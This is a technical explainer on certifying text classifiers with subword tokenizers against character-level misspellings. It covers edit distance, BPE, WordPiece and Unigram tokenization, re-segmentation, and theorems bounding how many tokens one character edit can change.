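# Certifying text models with subword tokenizers against character edits

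## Character edits, subword tokens and what a certificate promises

Robustness certification means proving how a machine learning model behaves when its input changes slightly. For a text classifier, which sorts text into classes such as spam and legitimate mail, the changes that matter are often misspellings. People misspell words by accident, and spammers do it on purpose to get past filters. A certificate for a message is a proof that no misspelling within a stated limit changes the class the model assigns to it.

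An intermediate step makes such proofs hard. Most language models do not take characters as input. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into chunks, or tokens, and the neural network receives only the numbers of those chunks. The classifier is therefore a composition,

f(x) = g(T(x)),

where x is the text, T the tokenizer and g the network. The attacker changes x, while the usual mathematics for proving things about neural networks applies to g. Between them stands T, and one changed character in x can replace much of T(x).

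### Edits, certificates and attacks

A character edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one character. The edit distance d(x, x′), or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of edits that turns x into x′. For example, "lower" is at distance 1 from both "lowar" and "lxower", which are at distance 2 from each other. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) defines the distance recursively. If one text is empty, the distance is the length of the other. If both texts start with the same character, the distance is unchanged when that character is dropped from both. Otherwise, it is 1 plus the smallest of the three distances that result from dropping the first character of x (a deletion), of x′ (an insertion) or of both (a substitution).

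A certificate of radius k at x is then a proof that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ k.

The texts x′ that satisfy the condition make up the perturbation set, and the certified radius at x is the largest k for which the proof succeeds. The definition does not require f(x) to be correct. A filter that labels every message legitimate has an unlimited certified radius but is useless, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a stated radius.

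Perturbation sets grow quickly with text length, alphabet size and edit distance. With only the 26 lower-case letters, "lower" has 281 neighbours at distance 1 (125 substitutions, 151 insertions, 5 deletions). A message of 200 characters over an alphabet of 100 symbols has nearly 40,000 neighbours at distance 1 and hundreds of millions at distance 2.

An attack searches this set for a text that changes the answer. If the search finds nothing, the model may be robust, or the search may have been poor. Past results give reason to suspect the search. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) notes that later attacks have routinely broken published defences, and that adversarial training (training on attacked examples) protects well against the attack used in training but less well against others. A sound certificate covers every text in the set, however an attacker finds it, as *CluCERT*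 (2025) stresses in its definition. But failing to certify an input does not show that a harmful edit exists, since the method's bounds may be too loose. The share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed edit therefore lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the best known attack, and the gap can be wide.

Certificates can also be deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic certificate follows from a calculation and holds outright if the calculation is correct. A probabilistic certificate comes from a procedure that draws random samples, and it holds with a stated confidence 1 − α. Huang and colleagues, for example, draw 4,000 random copies of each input to estimate the radius at 95% confidence. This means that, for any one input, the chance that random sampling leads the procedure to report too large a radius is at most 5%. A certificate that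 holds covers every text within the radius, not just 95% of them. Across 1,000 certified inputs, up to 50 certificates could be false on average.

### From text to tokens

A subword tokenizer is a fixed program that splits text, in stages, into tokens from a learned vocabulary. A token may be a whole common word, a fragment of a word or a single character.

The normalizer comes first, though some tokenizers leave it out. It cleans up the text by lowercasing, removing accents or unifying different Unicode encodings of the same character. Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used tokenizer library, gives an example in *Normalization and pre-tokenization*, a chapter of its online course. The normalizer of one version of BERT (a Google language model common in classification) turns "Héllò hôw are ü?" into "hello how are u?". Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundations of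 Tokenization*, count this merging of distinct texts as a defect because it can spoil the statistical estimation of a language model. But it helps certification slightly, because any edit that the normalizer undoes leaves T(x) unchanged, so the answer cannot change.

Next the pre-tokenizer splits the text into pieces, usually words, by a fixed rule that is often a regular expression. According to *Components*, a page of the Hugging Face library's documentation, the split is meant to keep later stages from building tokens across it. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) points out that "New York" therefore cannot become a single token in most common tokenizers. The rules vary between models. Given "Hello, how are you?" with a double space before "you", BERT's pre-tokenizer discards the extra space and produces six pieces. The pre-tokenizer for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, keeps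 each space attached to the word after it and produces seven pieces, one of them the extra space by itself. The one for Google's T5 splits only on spaces, leaves the punctuation attached and produces four. An attacker who types a second space therefore changes nothing for BERT but adds a piece for GPT-2.

The core algorithm then cuts each piece into tokens. Three such algorithms are in common use. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) is the most widespread. *LLBPE* (2026) lists the GPT family and Llama 3 among the models that use it. BPE began as a compression method, and Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Training starts from single characters (or bytes) and repeatedly joins the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a corpus into a new token, recording each merge in an ordered table, until the vocabulary is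 large enough. To tokenize a new piece, the program breaks it into characters and repeatedly applies the first merge in the table that fits.

Software libraries differ on whether to finish one merge everywhere before looking for a higher-priority one. Berglund and van der Merwe (2023), in *Formalizing BPE Tokenization*, prove that this makes no difference when the table is "proper", meaning that each merge joins only single characters or parts produced by earlier merges. Tables learned from a corpus in the normal way are proper.

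WordPiece, which BERT uses, tokenizes a word by repeatedly removing the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of what remains, regardless of merge order. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (Cognetta and Okazaki, 2024) gives the example of "bananas", which becomes bana|na|s when the vocabulary includes "ba", "na", "ban" and "bana". If no entry matches at some point, WordPiece replaces the entire word with one "unknown" token, as *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes. Inserting a single character that isn't in the vocabulary can therefore replace a whole word with the unknown token. Byte-level BPE doesn't need an unknown token, because its 256 starting symbols can represent any text.

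Unigram, the algorithm in T5, assigns each token a probability and picks the segmentation with the highest product of probabilities. *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) introduced it. Kudo found the best segmentation with the Viterbi algorithm, a standard dynamic-programming search, and also sampled other segmentations at random during training. Without that sampling, all three algorithms are deterministic. The same text always yields the same tokens, so f(x) = g(T(x)) has one value for each x.

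Many token sequences can spell the same text. The one that T outputs is the canonical tokenization. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, test whether a sequence is canonical by joining its tokens into text, tokenizing that text again, and checking that the result is the same sequence. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into T|hing, so Th|ing fails. The number of non-canonical sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text, and even "Hello, world" has hundreds. An attacker who can only type characters cannot feed any of them to the network, so a certificate against character edits has to cover only one token sequence per edited text, the canonical one. Together, these sequences form the tokenized perturbation set.

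### One edit, worked by hand

Our example is a BPE tokenizer with four merges, in this order of priority: (l, o), (lo, w), (e, r), (low, er). It closely resembles the toy example in Sennrich and colleagues' paper, and it is proper, so we can apply the merges in order from first to last. Its vocabulary is the single letters plus "lo", "low", "er" and "lower". The table below traces the original word and two misspellings through the merges.

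| Merge | lower | lowar | lxower |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | l · o · w · e · r | l · o · w · a · r | l · x · o · w · e · r |
| (l, o) | lo · w · e · r | lo · w · a · r | no match |
| (lo, w) | low · e · r | low · a · r | no match |
| (e, r) | low · er | no match | l · x · o · w · er |
| (low, er) | lower | no match | no match |
| Result | lower | low · a · r | l · x · o · w · er |

Seven token sequences spell "lower" with this vocabulary, low|er and l|o|w|er among them, but only the single token "lower" is canonical.

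Each misspelling is one character edit away from the original but shares no tokens with it. This change of token boundaries after an edit is called re-segmentation. It happens because later merges depend on earlier ones. The merge (lo, w) needs the output of (l, o), and (low, er) needs the outputs of (lo, w) and (e, r). The substitution in "lowar" prevents (e, r) and therefore (low, er), but "low" still forms. The x in "lxower" prevents the first merge, (l, o), so the front of the word stays in single letters. Other edits change the tokens less. For example, "lowers" becomes lower|s, which keeps the original token and adds one.

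T is discontinuous in the sense that two texts can differ by a single character edit while their token sequences have nothing in common. The term is loose here, because the strict definition of continuity is not very informative for functions between discrete sets. Real tokenizers behave this way too. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), adding a third s to "assembly" turns one token into "ass" and "sembly". For some real tokenizers, though, theorems limit how far the changes to the tokens can spread.

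The same example shows why the unit of a certificate matters. Token distance is edit distance counted in tokens, and from "lower" it is 3 to low|a|r and 5 to l|x|o|w|er. A proof that the network tolerates two token edits therefore covers neither misspelling. *CluCERT*'s radius counts substituted tokens in a sequence of fixed length, so no radius covers these misspellings, which change the number of tokens. Huang and colleagues' experiments count edits in words separated by spaces, which they distinguish from the tokens the model's tokenizer produces. A radius of 3 in such a paper has to be converted to character edits before it shows how many typos the certificate covers.

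A network first uses a token's number to look up a vector, called the embedding, in a table filled during training. The standard table has a separate row for each token, and the lookup does not use spelling. It therefore does not ensure that the vectors for "low", "a" and "r" together resemble the vector for "lower", a resemblance that might help the network treat the two spellings similarly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) proposes adding spelling information by summing extra vectors for a token's first 16 bytes.

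Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, examined six public language models and found that training mostly places a word closest to versions of itself with a capital letter, a leading space or a punctuation mark. In the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3-Base, the five nearest entries to "run" are all of this kind, and none is "running", "runner" or "ran". An edit that swaps "run" for "Run" may therefore move the input only a short way. A typical misspelling has no such nearby entry because it is seldom a token. Shravan also tested a small GPT-2-style model with an ordinary embedding table on 110 pairs of prompts, one clean and one with a single-character typo. The model's top guess for the next token stayed the same in 47.3% of the pairs. A classifier with two or four possible answers should change its answer less often than a model choosing among tens of thousands of tokens, but the architecture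 does not guarantee this.

### The proof methods

Three methods supply most of the proofs in this field.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with a box that contains every input the attacker can give the network, defined by a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate. It then computes, layer by layer, a box that must contain the output. If the lower bound on the predicted class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, no text in the perturbation set can change the prediction.

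Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one by altering the input at random many times, for instance by deleting words, and taking a majority vote over the existing classifier's predictions. Texts a few edits apart produce many of the same altered copies, so those edits cannot overturn a large enough majority. The method estimates the majority from samples, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence.

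A Lipschitz constant L bounds how much each edit can shrink the predicted class's lead over any other class, so if the lead is m, fewer than m/L edits cannot change the prediction. For a model with a subword tokenizer, the proof needs both a Lipschitz constant for g per token edit and a bound on how many token edits one character edit can cause after tokenization by T.

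## Stating the allowed edits and finding what the tokenizer makes of them

A proof about misspelled texts must specify exactly which operations the attacker may use, which characters the attacker may type, whether spaces may change, and the number of edits, k. The tokenizer turns each text these rules allow into a token sequence, and the network must give the same answer on every sequence.

### What the attacker may type

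Levenshtein distance counts insertions, deletions and substitutions, but some attackers can make only some of these edits. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), a paper on malware detection, defines an edit distance for any subset of the three operations. With substitutions alone, it becomes the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. Hamming distance is a poor measure of typos. For example, deleting the l of "lower" and adding an s at the end takes two edits, but the result, "owers", differs from "lower" at all five positions. Levenshtein distance counts a swap of two neighbouring letters, a common slip, as two edits, so a certificate for k = 1 does not cover changing "lower" to "lwoer".

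Leaving out operations also makes the distance depend on direction. Suppose a spammer can only insert characters. The filter receives the text after the insertions, and getting back to the original takes deletions, so a certificate computed for the received text has to cover deletions. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues handle this by collecting all texts from which the attacker could have produced the received one. This isn't necessary when all three operations are allowed, because the distance is then the same in both directions.

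The choice of operations and alphabet can change the size of the set a hundredfold. In their paper on Levenshtein certificates, Abad Rocamora and colleagues compare their setting with an earlier one that allowed only substitutions by neighbouring keys on an English keyboard. At k = 1, the largest perturbation set in the earlier work contained 206 texts for SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) and 722 for AG-News (news items). With all three operations and every character in the data except capitals, the largest sets contained 33,742 and 85,686. The keyboard version covers "lowet" but not "lowar". For byte-level BPE, the alphabet also determines how many bytes a single edit can change, because in UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte, an é takes two and most emoji take four.

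Narrow definitions of the allowed edits have misled people about robustness before. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined two defences against misspellings. Their designers had assumed that an attacker would never edit a word twice, never touch its first letter, never touch its last letter, leave words under four characters alone, and use only lower-case English letters. One defence groups similar spellings and gives the model only the group. Under all five restrictions, the paper's attack, Charmer, succeeded against this defence in 0.96% of cases. The rate rose to 98.09% when only the lower-case rule was lifted, 88.93% when only the first-letter rule was lifted, and 71.72% when only the last-letter rule was lifted. A certificate that assumed the same five restrictions could be valid and still not cover attacks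 that break any one of them.

Edits to spaces need a separate decision, because the pre-tokenizer usually splits text there. As *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes, BPE therefore gives the same word between spaces the same tokens every time, so inserting a letter inside one word doesn't change the tokens of the others. Deleting a space, however, joins two words into one piece and can change the tokens of both. Adding punctuation can also change where an adjacent word is split. In an example from *LiteToken*, typing a full stop before "assembly" produces ".as" and "sembly".

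Certificates for k = 1 or 2 edits are already worth having on short sentences. Against a BERT classifier trained on SST-2, Charmer changed the answer in every attempt and needed 1.47 character edits on average. On AG-News, whose texts are longer, it succeeded in 98.51% of attempts with an average of 3.68 edits. However, in the work on Levenshtein certificates, shorter sentences failed verification more often, even when the researchers checked every edited text.

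With these choices fixed, a program can generate the set. The method in the Charmer paper puts an empty slot before, between and after the letters, so "lower" has 5 letter slots and 6 empty ones. It then sets one slot to any of the 26 letters or to nothing, and removes any empty slots. That gives 11 × 27 = 297 results but only 282 different texts ("lower" and its 281 neighbours), because some edits produce the same text. For example, inserting an l on either side of the l in "lower" gives "llower". Repeating the step on each result, for k rounds in total, produces every text within k edits.

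### The tokenized perturbation set

Write B for the perturbation set. The tokenized perturbation set is T(B), the collection of sequences T(x′) for all x′ in B. Cognetta and Okazaki give an equivalent form, which they developed for a different purpose, forcing a language model's output to match a pattern:

{ t : concat(t) ∈ B and T(concat(t)) = t }.

Here concat(t) is the text formed by joining the tokens in t. The second condition keeps only canonical sequences. In the toy tokenizer of the previous section, low|a|r meets both conditions at k = 1, while l|o|w|a|r gives the same text but fails the second condition.

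If the tokens always spell the original text exactly, different texts have different token sequences, so T(B) is as large as B. A normalizer that turns different texts into the same text, for instance by removing accents, makes T(B) smaller.

A finite automaton can describe the set exactly and far more briefly than a list. It is a simple machine that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects it. For any text and any k, there is an automaton that accepts exactly the texts within k edits. Cognetta and Okazaki show how to convert an automaton over characters into one over tokens that accepts only canonical sequences. For BPE, the conversion takes polynomial time in the size of the automaton and the vocabulary. *Constructing a BPE Tokenization DFA* (2024) also builds automata that recognise correct BPE tokenizations, and reports that they need a modest number of states, though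 each state may have very many outgoing transitions when the alphabet is Unicode. A complete pipeline must also build in the pre-tokenizer's rules. The remaining difficulty is that an ordinary classifier takes one token sequence at a time, not an automaton. A prover must therefore either run the classifier on every sequence in the set, which soon takes too much computation, or enclose the set in a simpler shape.

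The toy tokenizer shows what that shape would have to contain. Since "lower" is a single token, its token distance to a misspelling is the number of tokens in the misspelling, minus one if "lower" is among them. The table covers all 281 single edits, and x stands for the new letter.

| Edit to "lower" | Resulting tokens | Distinct strings | Token distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| insert at the start or end | x · lower, lower · x | 52 | 1 |
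| delete w, e or r | lo · er, low · r, low · e | 3 | 2 |
| delete l or o | o · w · er, l · w · er | 2 | 3 |
| substitute w, e or r | lo · x · er, low · x · r, low · e · x | 75 | 3 |
| insert between w and e | low · x · er | 26 | 3 |
| substitute l or o | x · o · w · er, l · x · w · er | 50 | 4 |
| insert between o and w (not w) | lo · x · w · er | 25 | 4 |
| insert between e and r (not e or r) | low · e · x · r | 24 | 4 |
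| insert between l and o (not l or o) | l · x · o · w · er | 24 | 5 |

The distance averages 3.1 and depends on which merges the edit blocks. A letter inserted at either end blocks none. The maximum of 5 comes from edits like "lxower", where the new letter separates l from o and forms no merges itself.

The misspellings have between two and five tokens, so the members of T(B) differ in length. T(B) contains only canonical sequences. At k = 1 it includes some sequences at token distance 5 but leaves out nearly all those at distance 2, so it is not a ball in token distance, meaning the set of all sequences within some number of token edits.

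### Why a token certificate does not fit

A proof that the network's answer stays the same under any two token edits covers only 55 of the 281 misspellings. It doesn't cover "lowar", which is three token edits away. Yet even with the toy vocabulary of 30 tokens, about 3,500 sequences lie within two token edits of "lower". Nearly all of them are useless for this purpose because they are either non-canonical, such as low|er, or spell texts unlike the original, such as "zq".

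Enlarging the radius to 5 fixes the first fault but worsens the second. The ball now contains all 281 misspellings, but also about 159 million other sequences, because it includes every sequence of up to five tokens and every six-token sequence with "lower" in it. In a real vocabulary that has a token for each word, "higher" is one token edit from "lower" but four character edits. A classifier of economic news should change its answer when one word replaces the other. A token certificate of radius 5 requires the answer to stay the same, so the better the classifier, the more often the proof will fail for reasons unrelated to typos.

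Certificates for token substitutions alone fail sooner, because they cover only sequences of the original length. In the toy vocabulary, all 281 edits turn "lower" from one token into several, so a substitution certificate covers none of them at any radius. With a larger vocabulary, it would cover the few typos that produce another single token, such as "power".

Padding the sequences to a common length does not solve the problem. If "lowar" is three tokens and every other word is one, "the lower house passed it" has five tokens and the version with the typo has seven. After two padding tokens make the lengths equal, the sequences differ at six of the seven positions, because everything after the typo has moved two places. The number of differences grows with the length of the remaining text, although the token distance stays at 3. Huang and colleagues make the same objection about words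 in *CERT-ED*, since inserting a single word voids a substitution-based certificate.

Balls around the embeddings, which researchers often use in robustness training, have a similar limit. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) say in *Small Data, Big Noise* that these balls cannot cover character edits that break the tokenization. Their training method therefore enumerates character edits and uses gradients to pick the worst, which makes models more robust but does not certify them.

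Character edits are easier to convert into edits of whole words. Typing a letter inside a word changes one word. Typing a space inside a word splits it in two, which takes two word edits, a substitution and an insertion. Deleting a space also takes two. No character edit requires more than two word edits, so for a classifier that depends only on the sequence of words, a word-level Levenshtein certificate of radius r covers at least r/2 character edits, rounded down. But the certificate must also hold when any r words are deleted. Huang and colleagues' method lost the most accuracy on IMDB, a set of film reviews, and they suggest that the presence or absence of single words such as "not" may matter more in that task.

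Experiments suggest that robustness to character edits and robustness to token edits are separate in practice. The Charmer paper compares BERT models trained on SST-2 in three ways: normally, against one-character attacks, and against token replacements. Character training cut the success rate of one-character attacks from 64% to 20% but left that of token attacks at 95%. Token training cut the success rate of token attacks to 71%, but character attacks still succeeded 67% of the time, no better than with normal training. These results are for particular attacks, and a certified model could behave differently, but they give little reason to expect that one kind of robustness will carry over to the other.

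### How far typos move real token sequences

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured re-segmentation in real tokenizers. They applied two kinds of random noise to English text: character noise, which replaces each character with a random one with a set probability, and word dropout, which deletes each word with that probability. They then computed the token distance between the clean and the noisy text and divided it by the number of clean tokens. At a noise rate of 10%, five tokenizer families gave these results:

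| Tokenizer | Word dropout | Character noise |
|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM, BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| BPE (GPT-2) | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| BPE (Qwen2.5) | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| BPE (Llama) | 0.11 | 0.69 |

Character noise moved the token sequence six to ten times as far as word dropout did. Part of that gap arises because changing a tenth of the characters hits about 41% of five-letter words, whereas dropout removes only a tenth of the words. A certificate is measured in edits, so the figures per edit are more useful here. One character edit moved the sequence by 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, roughly two or three times as far as one word deletion, which moved it by 1.0 to 1.7.

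There is less evidence for languages other than English. *SuTRA* (2026) altered 10,000 words in each of Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati and compared the tokens before and after. For BPE, the overlap (shared tokens as a fraction of all tokens in either version) was 0.39, 0.31 and 0.32, respectively. Some of the alterations changed word endings, so the figures do not measure the effect of typos alone.

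Tao and colleagues then asked how much the models' outputs suffer. Nine sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a vector, kept 87–89% of their clean score on a sentence-similarity test under 10% word dropout. Under 10% character noise they kept 51–63%. The researchers summarise the disagreement between models as the standard deviation of the retained score divided by its mean, averaged over noise levels. It was 2.2% for word dropout and 14.2% for character noise. For 18 large language models, where they compared the predicted probabilities of the next token, it was 2.0% and 4.8%. Among embedding models that share a tokenizer, the spread under character noise fell to between 5.6% and 8.6%, which suggests that much of the disagreement starts in the tokenizer. (As Altıntaş and colleagues observe, tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to such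 noise.)

Two further experiments support that interpretation. In one, the researchers corrupted characters in contiguous blocks while keeping the overall noise rate fixed. Longer blocks touch fewer words. As the block length increased from 1 to 12 characters, the token distance fell from 0.73 to 0.36 and the spread between models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%.

The other compared CANINE, which reads single characters, with the subword models BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. All four received the same contrastive training, which teaches a model to give similar sentences similar vectors. At 10% character noise, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score and the others kept 49–55%, while under word dropout all four kept 85–90%. This is the most direct evidence that re-segmentation causes the damage, although CANINE also differs from the others in its earlier training. CANINE still lost 30% of its score without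 any re-segmentation, so removing the tokenizer does not by itself make a network robust to typos.

Training also affects how well models handle character noise. The same kind of contrastive training, applied to eight varied models, reduced their spread under word dropout from 14.3% to 2.8%, but reduced their spread under character noise only from 29.7% to 13.0%. Adding misspelled examples to BERT's training raised the score it kept at 10% character noise from 52% to 59%.

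Tao and colleagues point out that token distance does not fully determine the damage. At equal token distance, a word edit moved the model's representation about three times as much as a character edit. Removing a content word takes away meaning that a respelling partly preserves. A proof that only counts token edits cannot use this difference, so it has to assume that each edit is as harmful as the worst one in the ball, including replacements that no typo can cause.

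These measurements are all averages under random noise, but an attacker chooses where to type. In the toy example the average distance is 3.1, but inserting an x after the l gives a distance of 5. Larger merge tables allow much greater distances. *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding* (Nidhögg, 2026) considers tables in which the merges that build a token come before those that use it. It proves that the largest token distance one edit can cause, over all such tables, grows with the square of the number of merges.

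## Bounding how much of the token sequence one edit can change

The tokenizer constant is the largest token distance that a single character edit can cause. The smaller it is, the more character edits a given proof about token edits covers. A search of all 281 single-character edits to "lower" found a largest distance of 5 under the toy tokenizer. Bounding the distance for every text, or for several edits at once, requires a mathematical argument as well as a search.

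### Edits inside one piece

The pre-tokenizer supplies the simplest argument, since an edit that stays inside one piece leaves the tokens of all other pieces as they were. Suppose the piece has n bytes before the edit and n′ bytes after it. In byte-level BPE every token covers at least one byte, so the piece has at most n tokens before and at most n′ after. Turning one sequence into another never takes more edits than the longer one has tokens, because one can substitute along the shorter sequence and then insert or delete the rest. Therefore

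token distance ≤ max(n, n′) ≤ n + b,

where b is the number of bytes the edit adds. In UTF-8, b is at most 4 for an insertion, at most 3 for a substitution (an emoji in place of an English letter) and 0 for a deletion.

Anyone producing a certificate has the original text, so they can replace n with t, the piece's actual number of tokens, and the bound becomes max(t, n′). For "lower", which is one token, the bound is 6 for inserting a letter, 5 for substituting one and 4 for deleting one. The true maxima are 5, 4 and 3, each one less than the bound, because no single edit can block both the (l, o) and (e, r) merges. At least one of them still happens and reduces the token count.

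The token sequence can change more when k edits fall in different pieces than when they all fall in the same piece. After k edits, a piece of n bytes has at most n bytes plus those added, so its token distance is at most that total, whereas edits to k different pieces can each change a whole piece. For example, GPT-2's pre-tokenizer splits "the lower house passed it" into pieces of 3, 6, 6, 7 and 3 bytes, counting the leading spaces. Inserting two letters into " passed" changes the sequence by at most 9 tokens, while inserting one into " passed" and one into " house" changes it by at most 15. The worst case for k such insertions therefore has one in each of the k longest pieces.

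For ordinary English words, the bound is about 6 to 10 tokens per edit. Tao and colleagues measured averages of about 3 under random noise, so this worst-case bound is not wildly pessimistic.

### When the pieces themselves move

The argument assumes that the edit doesn't change how the pre-tokenizer splits the rest of the text. Some edits do, and then we should count every byte between the nearest points on either side of the edit where the old and new splits agree.

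Edits to spaces are the most common edits that change the pieces. Replacing the space before "passed" with a letter joins two pieces into a single 13-byte piece, such as " housexpassed". For an attacker limited to one-byte characters, allowing such edits raises the bound for a single edit in the example sentence from 8 tokens to 13. Typing a digit or punctuation mark into a word also changes the pieces, because GPT-2's rule separates letters, digits and other symbols. This splits the word but adds only the bytes of the typed character, so the bound for the original piece still holds.

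The bound for a single piece can fail on runs of digits. The pre-tokenizers of GPT-4 and Llama 3 cut these runs into groups of at most three, starting from the left. For example, they split 123456789012 into 123|456|789|012. Typing a 5 in front gives 512|345|678|901|2, which shares no group with the original. The distance is 5, but the bound for a piece of three bytes is 4. Treating the whole run of digits as the piece fixes this. If every group is a single token, inserting a digit then gives a distance of at most n/3, rounded up, where n is the number of digits in the longer run.

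Runs of whitespace cause a similar problem. GPT-style rules attach the last space of a run to the following word, if there is one, so the text after the run affects the piece containing the other spaces. Some rules also group blanks and newlines up to the last newline into one piece, so typing a newline at the end of a long indentation can move the whole indentation into a different piece. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *TokTier*, a system for re-tokenizing only part of a text, looked for a fixed distance beyond which an edit has no effect. Digit grouping and these two whitespace rules produced counterexamples to every fixed-distance rule they formulated.

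Pieces can be very long in text without spaces between words. Berglund and van der Merwe give Thai, Chinese and Japanese as examples, along with minified program code, from which a tool has removed unnecessary spaces. GPT-2's pre-tokenizer treats 40 Chinese characters without punctuation as one run of letters. At three bytes each, they make a 120-byte piece, and the bound for one inserted character is 123 tokens.

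Since a piece can have any length, the pre-tokenizer gives no bound that holds for all texts. A certificate doesn't need one, because it covers only the texts within k edits of a particular input x, and k edits can join only pieces that x already contains. The bound can therefore be computed separately for each input. It will be small for an English sentence and large for a Chinese paragraph or a long serial number.

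### Tokens before the edit

Inside a long piece, BPE behaves as it would without a pre-tokenizer, so a tighter bound has to come from the merge table. Changes to the tokens before the edit are easier to bound than changes to the tokens after it.

Berglund and van der Merwe proved in 2023 that, for a proper table with m merges, appending text to a string changes at most the string's last m tokens. Their proof applies the merges in order of priority. The first merge can join the appended text to the last token of the old string, but it cannot cross an earlier boundary between the old tokens, because it would have done so without the appended text. Each later merge can reach one token further back. In the toy tokenizer, "lowe" is low|e, and appending r gives "lower", so two tokens change, while the bound is four. No smaller bound in terms of m holds for all tables, because Berglund and van der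 Merwe give a chain of m merges in which one appended letter changes exactly m tokens.

The bound is far too loose for real merge tables. GPT-2 has 50,000 merges and its longest token has 128 bytes, so the theorem limits the change to the last 6,400,000 bytes. In November 2026, Nidhögg's paper on the left ripple computed the exact figure, 129 bytes. Its program follows only the chains of merges that a real string can trigger, and it runs in about a second. Within a single piece, the figure is 129 bytes for runs of letters, 65 for runs of symbols, 42 for runs of digits and 1 for whitespace.

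An edit in the middle of a text can be treated like an appended string, because the original and edited texts share a beginning and then continue differently. No continuation changes the tokenization of more than the last 129 bytes of the shared beginning, so all earlier tokens are the same in both texts.

### Tokens after the edit

No comparable bound holds to the right of the edit. Berglund and van der Merwe give the example of the merge table (c, ab), (ab, c), (a, b), which tokenizes "abcabcabc" as abc|abc|abc. Inserting a c at the front lets the first merge apply before the second can, so the result is cab|cab|cab|c. Every token changes, however many times "abc" is repeated.

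In this table, two merges use the token "ab" before the merge that produces it. A table is ordered if no merge uses a token before the merge that produces it. The toy table is ordered, and so are the GPT-2 table and OpenAI's later cl100k and o200k tables. For ordered tables, Nidhögg shows that how much of the token sequence one edit can change depends on how the change is measured.

An edit's effect can be measured by how far the token boundaries move relative to the original characters, or by the token distance. A table with the single merge (a, a) shows how these measures can differ. It splits "aaaa" into aa|aa, and typing another a in front gives aa|aa|a. Relative to the four original letters, the boundaries have moved from after the second letter to after the first and third, so every original letter now belongs to a different stretch of text. In a row of 2n letters, the same edit affects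 all 2n of them. But the new token sequence only has an extra "a" at the end, so the token distance is 1. Token distance is the relevant measure for a proof about a network, because the network receives only the token sequence. Boundary movement matters for software that stores which characters each token covers and needs to update only part of that record.

Nidhögg gives a simple test for whether boundary movement has a limit. A self-pair is a merge (t, t) that joins two copies of the same token. It is effective if the merges ranked before it turn the text tt into t|t, leaving two copies to join. An ordered table has unlimited boundary movement exactly when it contains an effective self-pair.

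A self-pair joins a row of identical tokens two by two from the left. Adding one more copy at the front shifts the pairing by one place along the whole row, and later merges can remove boundaries but never restore them. Without an effective self-pair, the places where a given merge applies never overlap, so each merge can extend the disturbance past at most one more token, the one on its right-hand side. The total length of these right-hand tokens therefore limits the disturbance. In the toy table they are "o", "w", "r" and "er", which gives a limit of five letters. Typing an l in front of "ower" changes o|w|er into the single token "lower" and disturbs four letters.

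GPT-2's table has 244 self-pairs, all effective. The first is its forty-second merge, (l, l), so a long row of l's behaves like the row of a's above. The cl100k, o200k and Llama 3 tables start with a merge of two spaces, so a long row of spaces behaves the same way in them. These results apply to the merge tables alone. In the full tokenizer, a disturbance can't spread past the end of a piece as long as the edit doesn't change how the text is split into pieces.

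### A finite bound that is too large to use

Token distance has a limit for every ordered table, even one with self-pairs. Nidhögg proves that for a table of m merges, one inserted, deleted or substituted character changes the sequence by at most

(m + 1)(m + 2) / 2 tokens.

The proof aligns the two token sequences and tracks the stretches where they differ. They start with one differing stretch of one symbol. If there are k stretches, applying a merge throughout both texts increases their total length by at most k + 1. Only a self-pair merge can create a new stretch, and it creates at most one. After m merges, the total length is therefore at most 1 + 2 + 3 + … + (m + 1), which is the formula above. With one merge the bound is 3. The table (a, b) reaches this bound because inserting "c" turns "ab", which is one token, into "acb", which is three.

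For the toy table's four merges, the bound is 15. A sharper theorem for tables without effective self-pairs gives 1 + 3m/2, rounded up, which is 7 here. The bound from the piece's length in bytes was 6 for "lower", and the true value was 5, so even for this small table, counting bytes gives a tighter bound than counting merges.

The difference is very large on real merge tables. GPT-2 has m = 50,000 merges, which gives a bound of 50,001 × 50,002 / 2 = 1,250,075,001 tokens. A refined version of the theorem takes into account the number of self-pairs, r, and gives a bound of 2m + 1 + rm − r(r + 1)/2. The table below applies both formulas to the merge counts in the paper.

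| Merge table | Merges | Self-pairs | Bound from merges | Bound using self-pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,000 | 244 | 1.25 billion | 12.3 million |
| cl100k | 100,000 | 305 | 5.0 billion | 30.7 million |
| o200k | 199,742 | 513 | 19.9 billion | 102.7 million |
| Llama 3 | 127,066 | 454 | 8.1 billion | 57.8 million |

(The Llama 3 row uses an ordered list that Nidhögg derived from the ranks of the tokens, because the published merge list is not ordered.)

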